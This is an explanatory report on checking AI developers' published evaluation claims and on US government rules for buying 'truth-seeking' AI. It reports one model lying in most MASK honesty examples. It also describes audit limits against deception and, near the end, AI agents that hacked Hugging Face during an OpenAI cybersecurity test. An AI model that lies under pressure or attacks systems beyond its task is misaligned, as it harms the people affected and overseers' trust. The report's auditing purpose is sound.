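Besides printing a warning, a certifier could allow developers to cite a certified test only if they also published results from tests of related traits, certified or not. For the business-plan test, these might measure how often a model leaves out a serious flaw and how much it flatters people about their personal lives. If the approval gap shrank from one model to the next while omissions became more frequent, readers could see that the harm had shifted from one trait to another.

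## Checking the claims in model cards

A developer can use a certified sycophancy test and still publish the wrong number. Its staff might test an earlier version of the model, miscount the replies, or run the test three times and report only the best result. A verifier tries to find out whether the published number is accurate.

How far the verifier gets depends mostly on access.

| What the verifier has | What it can check | What could still be wrong |
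|---|---|---|
| The published document | Whether the claim is complete, and whether its numbers agree with one another | The developer may have run or scored the test badly |
| The public model, with the questions and settings | Whether the score reproduces | The developer may have tested a different version |
| The tested version as well as the public one | Whether the tested model is the one released | The developer may have left out other results |
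| Internal test logs and interviews with staff | Whether unfavourable results are missing | Somebody may have hidden or altered the records |

SpaceXAI's reported 20.4% bias rate for Grok 4.5 fails the first check in the table because the model card doesn't include the test questions. Without them, even someone with unlimited access to Grok couldn't repeat the test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates replication (running a test again) from methodology review (examining its design) in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The two methods catch different mistakes. A reviewer might notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to do harm, but would miss a programming error that shows up only when the test runs. Replication can catch that error, but it requires a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring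 rules, which the Forum says are often hard to get. Assessors therefore tend to replicate only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

### What Evaluation Cards found

Evaluation Cards, launched in June 2026, automates much of the check for completeness. The software treats a blank field as a claim that was not made, so it never fills a gap with an estimate. The EvalEval Coalition also keeps developers' results separate from outsiders' results, even when both tested the same model on the same benchmark, and links each score to its source.

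Each record answers four questions:

- Does it include the settings that someone would need to run the test again?
- How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark has anyone filled in?
- Who reported the score, the developer or somebody else?
- Do scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%?

The coalition applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a minimal re-run. Most tests need only two such settings, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum length of a reply. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its description filled in.

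Developers documented their tests less thoroughly than outsiders did. On 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings needed to re-run the tests, and developers supplied none. These figures may make developers look somewhat more secretive than they are. The EvalEval Coalition acknowledges that a field can also be blank because nobody captured the information, and a setting published only in a PDF could easily be left out of the database.

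However, two settings are very little to require. A sycophancy score could pass this check with no information about the system prompt or the grader, either of which can change the score by many points.

Outside confirmation is also scarce. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't take into account. On a test with 100 questions, two honest runs can easily differ by five points.

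The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* says that the database shows how auditable a claim currently is, but doesn't certify models or replace an audit. The database is probably most useful for deciding where to look next. For example, a journalist could use it to find out that only the developer has reported an honesty score for a model, and then ask somebody else to test the model's honesty independently.

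### Meta's honesty score

Meta's May 2026 report on its Code World Model (CWM), which writes and reasons about code, contains a claim that outsiders can largely check. Meta wrote that CWM scored around 45% on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

| Model | Ordinary honesty score | Score without the "no belief" examples |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% |
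| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| CWM, final answer only | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| CWM, with its written reasoning | 62.7% | 55.5% |

The 88.3% doesn't match either of the figures for gpt-oss-120b. This is probably a mistake, but it hardly matters because the models differ by at least 26 points on every version of the score.

The other problem, which is more likely to mislead, is that Meta's 45% leaves out the examples in which CWM gave inconsistent answers and so had no clear belief to contradict. The ordinary score counts those examples as honest, and CWM got 52.6% on it. The 45% isn't directly comparable with the scores of about 96% at the top of Scale Labs' leaderboard, which use a different scoring rule and a different set of examples.

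To confirm the comparison with gpt-oss-120b, a verifier would need:

- the weights of both models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, which are public, and some assurance that Meta tested those versions;
- the same MASK examples, of which Meta says it used 1,000;
- the system prompts and settings, which Meta gives (CWM ran with an instruction to reason before answering, and gpt-oss-120b with no system prompt and its reasoning set to "high");
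- the grading model, its version and its instructions;
- the text the grader saw for each model, since CWM gains about 11 points when the grader also reads its reasoning;
- the number of runs per example and the rule for combining them;
- the label on each reply, whether honest, evasive, a lie or no belief.

The system prompt is especially important to check because it can change a model's score. When Meta told CWM to look for conflicts between a request and its own knowledge, the score rose from 44.8% to 56.8%. CWM is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the people who deploy it choose the prompt. Meta assumed that they would use the settings that get the best general performance. Even if a verifier confirms the 44.8% score, the model may perform differently for the users of a company that chose another prompt.

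Meta also published a breakdown for 387 of the examples. CWM gave 92 honest answers, 58 evasive ones and 237 lies. Meta's scoring rule counts evasions as honest, so the score is (92 + 58)/387 = 38.8%. Readers who think evasions shouldn't count as honest can use the breakdown to calculate the share of honest answers, which is 23.8%. They can also add up the counts to confirm that the total is 387, since the report gives it as 387 in one place and 397 in another.

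A verifier should check how a model card describes its results as well as the numbers themselves. Meta calls CWM's honesty "comparable" to that of the other models except gpt-oss-120b. But CWM scored 5 points below Llama 4 Maverick, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, so "slightly worse" might have been a fairer description.

Meta ran all four models itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that developers reran the rival models under a single set-up for only eight of the reports. For 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. When a score is copied, the reader can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or from how each company tested them. Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party.

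### When a re-run disagrees

Suppose a model card reports that a model got 460 of 500 questions right (92%), and a verifier who repeats the test counts 440 (88%). The verifier has to work out whether chance could explain the gap.

If the verifier knows only the two totals, it has to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

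which makes the 4-point gap about 2.1 standard errors. A gap that large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. This is suspicious, but few verifiers would want to accuse a company of misreporting on the strength of it.

Now suppose the developer has published its result on every question.

| | Right in the re-run | Wrong in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the developer's run** | 430 | 30 |
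| **Wrong in the developer's run** | 10 | 30 |

The 460 questions on which the runs agree have nothing to say about the difference between them. On the other 40, if only chance were at work, each run should come out ahead about equally often. Instead the developer's run came out ahead 30 times and the re-run 10 times. Statisticians use McNemar's test for this:

(30 − 10)/√(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2 standard errors.

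A gap like that would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The totals haven't changed, but the evidence is much stronger because the calculation now accounts for both runs having used the same questions, instead of treating the questions' difficulty as luck.

Item-level results don't always strengthen the case against the developer. The same totals could arise if the runs disagreed on as many as 100 questions, split 60 to 40 in the developer's favour, or on just 20, all in its favour. The difference between the runs would be 2.0 standard errors in the first case and about 4.5 in the second. A verifier who has only the totals can't tell which case applies.

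*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of all submissions, covering each organisation at least once per cycle, and flag any result outside the reported confidence interval. If a developer reports 92% with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, this rule would flag a re-run of 88% but not one of 90%. Yet the rule can miss a statistically significant gap. If the two runs disagreed on only 14 questions, and the developer's run was right on 12 of them, the gap between 92% and 90% would be about 2.7 standard errors.

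The list of questions also helps explain a gap. If most of the 30 lost answers stop in mid-sentence, the verifier probably set a shorter maximum length than the developer, and nobody misreported anything. If all 30 concern the developer's own products, the gap deserves further investigation.

Publishing the results for each question is one of the easiest ways for a developer to make its claims checkable. If the questions have to stay secret, the developer can publish a number and a verdict for each one and give the text only to the verifier.

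### Switched models and missing results

If a score doesn't reproduce, the developer may have tested a different model from the one it released. This is easy to check for an open-weight model, because the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file it tested and anyone can compare it with the file they downloaded. For a model that runs on the company's own computers, a verifier can compare the behaviour of the tested and public versions. If the tested version answers yes to an ambiguous question in 70 of 100 tries and the public version does so in 50 of 100, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors. A few dozen such questions would make a fairly sensitive test. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, though, because the company may have changed only how the model handles topics that the questions don't cover.

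Readers have a harder time finding out what a developer left out. Meta says it also tested CWM for power-seeking and for failures of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). It says the results weren't concerning, and that it omitted them because the research was too immature to interpret. That may well be right, but readers know about the omitted results only because Meta mentioned them.

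Preregistration would make missing scores easy to notice, because developers would announce their tests, and the model versions they planned to test, before seeing any results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such an announcement, but it is empty for every benchmark in the database.

Otherwise the verifier has to see the company's internal test logs and have some reason to think they are complete. Auditors can look for undisclosed training runs by comparing a company's account with its use of computing power. This would hardly work for an honesty test, because 1,000 short prompts use too little computing power to notice.

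### Epoch AI's re-runs

Epoch AI, a research group, checked whether published scores on the science test GPQA Diamond could be reproduced by running the test itself on one leading model from each of eight companies. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and grading only the most common answer.

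Developers published the scores for seven of the models. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven developer scores were higher than Epoch's, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points, and DeepSeek's was 0.2 lower. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence of inflation.

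The comparison couldn't have detected slightly inflated scores. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the test would have flagged a developer's score only if it was roughly 4 to 6 points too high, and a company that added two points to every result would have passed. Much of that uncertainty presumably comes from the limited number of questions. The developers' runs used the same questions, so having the results for each question would have made the comparison more precise.

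Developers don't seem to invent large gains on well-known public tests, where anyone could catch them. It is less clear whether this extends to truth-seeking scores. GPQA has fixed answers, but an honesty or bias score depends heavily on the prompt and the grader, so a developer has much more room to choose favourable conditions without reporting a false number.

### METR's view from inside

Some claims are about evidence that outsiders never see. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic said it had not yet reached the threshold but, according to SiliconANGLE, also said it was less confident of this than before.

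*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, the independent evaluator, read the private report and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

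METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On the 1.97 indicator, "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true, so a verifier who checked only for truth would have passed it. But a reader would probably infer a figure well below 2, much as Mary's boyfriend got the wrong idea about Valentino. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

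This doesn't contradict Epoch's result, because the two organisations checked different kinds of claim. Epoch re-ran a public test with fixed answers. METR examined a summary of uncertain internal evidence, where the company had to choose what to emphasise. A statement such as "our model is unbiased" resembles the second kind more than a GPQA score does.

METR (2026) found a mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. A verdict of only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" would have left out most of these details, including the survey's weaknesses and METR's reason for accepting the conclusion.

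Giving evaluators access to private evidence creates a new problem, because readers can't check the evaluators' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say where redactions mattered, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take a good deal on METR's word.

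The terms of external reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card before METR approved it. METR (2026) notes that this work, based partly on ten business days of testing, was not meant to verify compliance with any policy threshold and did not assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). METR's name in the card therefore doesn't support claims about the model's honesty.

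### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies can't earn well-founded trust just by publishing more. Some relevant details are legitimately secret because they would help competitors or attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Readers can also rarely tell from public documents whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work, so the paper proposes that independent auditors examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

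The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how deeply auditors examined a company.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks of testing through a developer interface, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
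| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs and staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

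Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

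METR's ten days of testing with Opus 5.5 look roughly like AAL-1. METR's study of research acceleration went deeper in some respects. According to Brinsa, the study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR received internal training metrics and time with researchers. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

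The levels also reflect a worry about what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws wrong conclusions about a company from correct findings about the part examined. A company has many models and changes them constantly, so an auditor might confirm that the flagship model doesn't flatter users when most users talk to a cheaper one that does. Or the company might rewrite the system prompt a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

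### From safety claims to truth-seeking claims

Much of this would also apply to truth-seeking. "Independently verified" would mean far more in a model card if the verifier also had to say what it had access to and what it couldn't have detected. Automatic lapsing seems even more important for honesty than for dangerous abilities, since Meta moved CWM's score by 12 points just by changing the system prompt.

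Claims about truth-seeking should often be easier to verify than safety claims, too. A safety auditor may need to test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, whereas the behavior that matters for truth-seeking is mostly that of the public product, which anyone can observe. Re-running a set of 1,000 prompts also costs far less than an AAL-1 audit. And companies have weaker grounds for redaction, because a list of the questions on which a model flattered its users would be of little use to competitors and none to attackers. Selective reporting is the exception, because cherry-picked results first become detectable at AAL-2, and a verifier who wants to rule them out will need to see internal logs for either kind of claim.

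AAL-3 and AAL-4 seem excessive for checking a sycophancy score. They are meant for situations in which a hidden training run could be catastrophic, and few people would send inspectors to a data centre to check how much a chatbot flatters its users.

Brundage and colleagues focus on serious harms, and they give invented citations in a book on machine learning as an example of an incident outside their scope. Safety auditors who follow their priorities might not look at truth-seeking at all, because most failures of truth-seeking also do little damage individually and matter because there are so many. A separate, much cheaper check would probably suit these failures better than an addition to a safety audit.

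A safety claim is usually that a model falls below some threshold, so the verifier can concentrate on one company's model, whereas claims about truth-seeking are often comparisons between models. To check Musk's statement that Grok 4.5 was "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors, a verifier would have to run the competitors' models too, using the same questions and grader, with each product's own system prompt switched on.

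## The US rule that AI bought by government must be truth-seeking

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include terms on truth-seeking in new contracts for language models. A supplier that doesn't meet them can lose the contract, so its income may now depend on what "truth-seeking" means and how it is tested.

### Two principles

The rule begins with the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It tells agency heads to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

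- Truth-seeking means that a model is truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must give priority to objectivity, scientific inquiry and getting history right, and it must "acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable sources are incomplete or conflict.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

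This legal definition of truth-seeking covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. It doesn't mention resisting pressure or revising an answer when good evidence turns up. A model that gives in whenever a user objects would break the rule only if it gave false answers as a result.

The definition also makes no allowance for error. Every current model sometimes states falsehoods, so on a literal reading none complies. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether a system could feasibly have known better. The order has no such test, although it required the officials who wrote the detailed guidance to account for technical limitations.

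The neutrality principle is partly a rule against hidden slant. Under the order, suppliers can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company that instructed its model to favour low taxes, and published the instruction, might therefore comply, even though the model would hardly be neutral. Disclosure doesn't satisfy the truth-seeking principle, because a model that gets facts wrong is still untruthful even if its maker discloses the errors.

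The order describes three incidents, all of which concern DEI. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Suppliers could reasonably infer that the administration worries more about some slants than others.

### The December memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, turned the order into instructions. On 11 December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum keeps both definitions but drops the words "such as DEI".

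An agency that wants to buy a language model must request at least four things from the supplier:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which Vought notes will often include benchmark scores;
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a channel through which users can tell the supplier about outputs that violate the principles.

The agency may ask for more documents if the planned use calls for them, for instance when the public will talk to the model directly. These can cover system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. They can also include the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

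Agencies should avoid making suppliers hand over model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. This limits tests of truth-seeking only slightly, because they mostly measure observable behavior.

Agencies also need their own process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles, so complaints don't go only to the company that made the product. Contracts should make the documentation requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the executive order the supplier pays the cost of removing the model.

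Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can.

### What the memorandum leaves open

The memorandum doesn't name a benchmark, so a supplier can apparently meet the minimum by sending a model card without any honesty or bias score. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5, which gives an unexplained bias rate of 20.4%, and its card for Grok 4.6, which has no bias test, would both seem to be enough.

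Agencies that request the additional documents will learn more, but they may still be unable to compare suppliers. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test but doesn't specify the prompts, the grader or the number of runs. A supplier of GPT-5.5 could honestly report that 16% or 80% of the model's answers were left-only, depending on the test conditions and questions. A contracting officer comparing two percentages might not notice that the methods differed, though a specialist would.

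The rule sets no pass mark either. An agency must obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but it judges compliance without a shared threshold, so one agency could accept a bias rate of 20% and another could reject it.

M-26-04 also does not assign anyone to check the supplier's figures. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, does require independent evaluation. M-26-04 complements that memorandum but does not repeat the requirement, so a contracting officer who works only from M-26-04 could easily miss it.

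OMB had some reason to leave these matters open. The executive order told it to avoid being too prescriptive, and different uses call for different tests. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. M-26-04 also lets agencies develop general testing standards for the whole government, so NIST could write a common test, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

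### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a ready-made contract clause. It applies where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run national laboratories.

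The clause changes both definitions. Truth-seeking now means being "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate outputs with documented limitations, which a real model could achieve. Neutrality becomes stricter in one respect. The executive order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements, while the Energy Department also forbids a system to systematically favour or disfavour any viewpoint in its default behaviour, even if its developers did not intend it.

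Read literally, that wording conflicts with truth-seeking. For example, an accurate answer about evolution disadvantages the view that evolution didn't happen. A sensible official would presumably not enforce the clause that way, but it doesn't limit neutrality to questions on which the evidence or people's values are divided.

The contractor tests its own system for bias, repeats the checks every year and gives the department summaries on request. The clause describes the test suites as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions. A contractor that writes them can choose easy ones, and a government that writes them can decide which slants to look for. The accompanying guidance for officials says suppliers should support "independent testing", but the clause doesn't require an independent tester.

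If a contractor fails to comply, it first gets a chance to correct the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or terminate the contract.

### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its wording applies to more agencies than the Energy Department's. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), included both principles and named DEI as a dogma. Under the draft, the government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and did not have to disclose them.

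The draft that followed on 17 June dropped the reference to DEI but kept the principles (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Under that draft, the government would have revealed its benchmarks only when it cited them to justify action against a supplier (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

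The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements.

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | The contractor must make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually |
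| Neutrality | The same efforts to prevent manipulation in favour of dogmas, and a ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements | No general ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | The supplier pays reasonable costs | The supplier pays no more than 25% of the order's value |

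Both versions require contractors to make efforts toward truthfulness, whereas the executive order requires the models themselves to be truthful. Requiring efforts is more realistic, like Evans and colleagues' negligence standard, but it makes test scores less decisive. A high rate of false answers would breach a duty to be truthful, but it is only evidence that a contractor didn't try hard enough. The contractor might respond that its competitors' models do no better.

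Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. They can do this reliably only if they run the same test before and after each change. Even then, a company and an agency could easily disagree about what is material. For example, Grok's dishonesty rate on SpaceXAI's version of MASK nearly tripled between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but the increase was only 1.2 percentage points.

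GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of commercial contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording could change again.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, but that the army, navy and other parts of the department can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The guidance includes a form for choosing which documents to request, standard language for inviting bids, and contract terms.

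This flexibility makes sense for a department that buys both chatbots and logistics software. It also means two offices buying the same model could request different evidence and reach different conclusions.

### Contracts already signed

M-26-04 has less force over contracts that agencies had already signed. Agencies should add the new terms to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, because the government had already contracted with most of the leading developers. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency.

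Grok was also an early test of enforcement. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that the model violated the executive order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok writes that by late March 2026 the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use.

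Financial penalties may not deter a company that sells at a token price. If an agency placed a $0.42 order under GSA's final clause, the 25% cap would limit the supplier's liability for removal costs to about ten cents. The supplier would presumably care much more about losing access to millions of federal users or getting a bad performance record.

### Disclosure or pressure

Supporters can argue that the rule asks suppliers for openness without prescribing their answers. The order lets companies take different approaches, and OMB mostly asks for documents that a careful developer would have anyway. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reports that Vought presented the measures as a way to increase trust. The White House accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models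 work, but argues that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

That distinction has some merit. A public agency that uses a chatbot to explain benefits has good reason to want accurate, nonpartisan answers. Even some critics accept the aim. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it is hard to criticise testing for bias.

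She objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean very different things to different people. She worries that officials could label some content "ideological" and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. The law firm Baker Botts raised a related problem with the March draft, which had no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. An official might regard a company's programme for testing whether its model treats men and women differently as ideological, even though some state laws require such testing.

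Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the final GSA clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did. He still sees some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", because an administration could interpret accuracy and objectivity broadly. A phone call about an upcoming contract might be enough, and would leave no test result to examine.

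The free-speech problem is more serious if the pressure affects what people outside government read. Maintaining separate models for agencies and everyone else may be expensive for developers. If a company changes its only model to keep a federal contract, the government has indirectly changed the answers private users get. American law gives the government wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to use its money to control speech elsewhere. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for funds to fight HIV and AIDS.

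It is unclear how this reasoning would apply to a language model. A contract term that covers only the version configured for government seems easier to defend than one that covers how the developer trained the underlying model. The order concerns how models are "developed", and GSA's final clause covers their design, training and configuration, so both apply to more than the government's version.

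Suppliers' more practical complaint is that many of them don't control the models they sell. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a coalition of contractors told GSA that such companies cannot generally guarantee a model's neutrality. Palantir, which offers other developers' models through its software, asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

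### The case for independent measurement

Hickok wants the government to stop relying on suppliers' own scores. Companies can tune their systems to popular benchmarks, and the AI industry often designs those benchmarks. She interviewed more than 20 public purchasing professionals, who all agreed that robust evaluation is needed and said it should be independent.

She also doubts that a language model can meet the truthfulness requirement, because it has no mechanism for determining what is factual. This matters less for testing than she suggests, because a tester can compare answers with a reference and count the errors without knowing how the model produced them.

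In July, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Suppliers would then know in advance how the government would judge their products, and could challenge a flawed test before they lost a contract because of it.

Hickok and the software companies want different things, but a public method used by an independent tester could give both much of what they ask for. The government could keep the test questions secret while they are in use and publish the rest of the method.

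### What certified methods could repair

A certified method would do the most to make suppliers' evidence comparable. OMB or GSA could require every supplier to report results from the same certified flip test, so an agency would no longer have to compare one company's 20% result with another's 5% result from an unknown procedure. For the truth-seeking principle, agencies could add certified tests of calibration and of whether a system holds back when evidence is missing. These tests closely match the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

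A certified test would also help companies that resell models. The developer could supply the test's results for the underlying model, and the reseller would need to repeat the test only on the version it sells, which could score differently because of the reseller's own system prompt.

Agencies would still need to verify suppliers' figures or commission their own tests, because the certificate would cover only the method.

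The pass mark is harder to set because it is partly a political choice. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a pass mark of 95% would narrowly admit Claude Opus 4.1 but exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94%. A pass mark of 90% would admit both. An official who set the mark after seeing the scores could therefore decide which suppliers qualify.

Small differences between scores make this worse. With 1,350 pairs of prompts, the standard error of the gap between 95% and 94% is about 0.9 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so the test can't reliably tell those two models apart. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing the pass mark before anyone runs the test, and by rejecting a model only when its score is below the mark by more than the margin of error.

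A certifier also cannot decide what the government means by "ideological". It could confirm that a test treats both sides of listed topics alike, but officials would still choose the topics. A technically sound test with questions only on race and gender could miss a model that slants its answers on taxes or foreign policy. The certificate should therefore list the topics, and an agency that claims to test for neutrality in general should cover the slants that each party complains about.

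Public results from a common test would at least make selective enforcement easier to see. If two suppliers had the same score and an agency suspended only one, journalists and competitors could ask why. But GSA's final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, so an official who wanted to punish a supplier might not need to cite a score.

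## Who may certify, who pays and how capture is prevented

Before an agency could require certified tests from its suppliers, someone would have to certify them. An evaluator needs access to models, money for staff and computing, and expertise. AI developers control much of all three. They decide who sees their internal records, can outbid most universities and charities for staff, and already employ many of the people best able to check their work.

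This creates a risk of capture, in which an outside body comes to serve the companies it checks or politicians with power over it. Capture can happen without bribes, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its reports, and so does one whose budget depends on an official who dislikes its findings.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let outside researchers study the incident. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

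METR charged no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits for running AI models and used about $400,000 worth. The researchers relied heavily on AI because they had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits and that the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

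OpenAI had other kinds of control too:

- It chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope.
- It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those the report points out.
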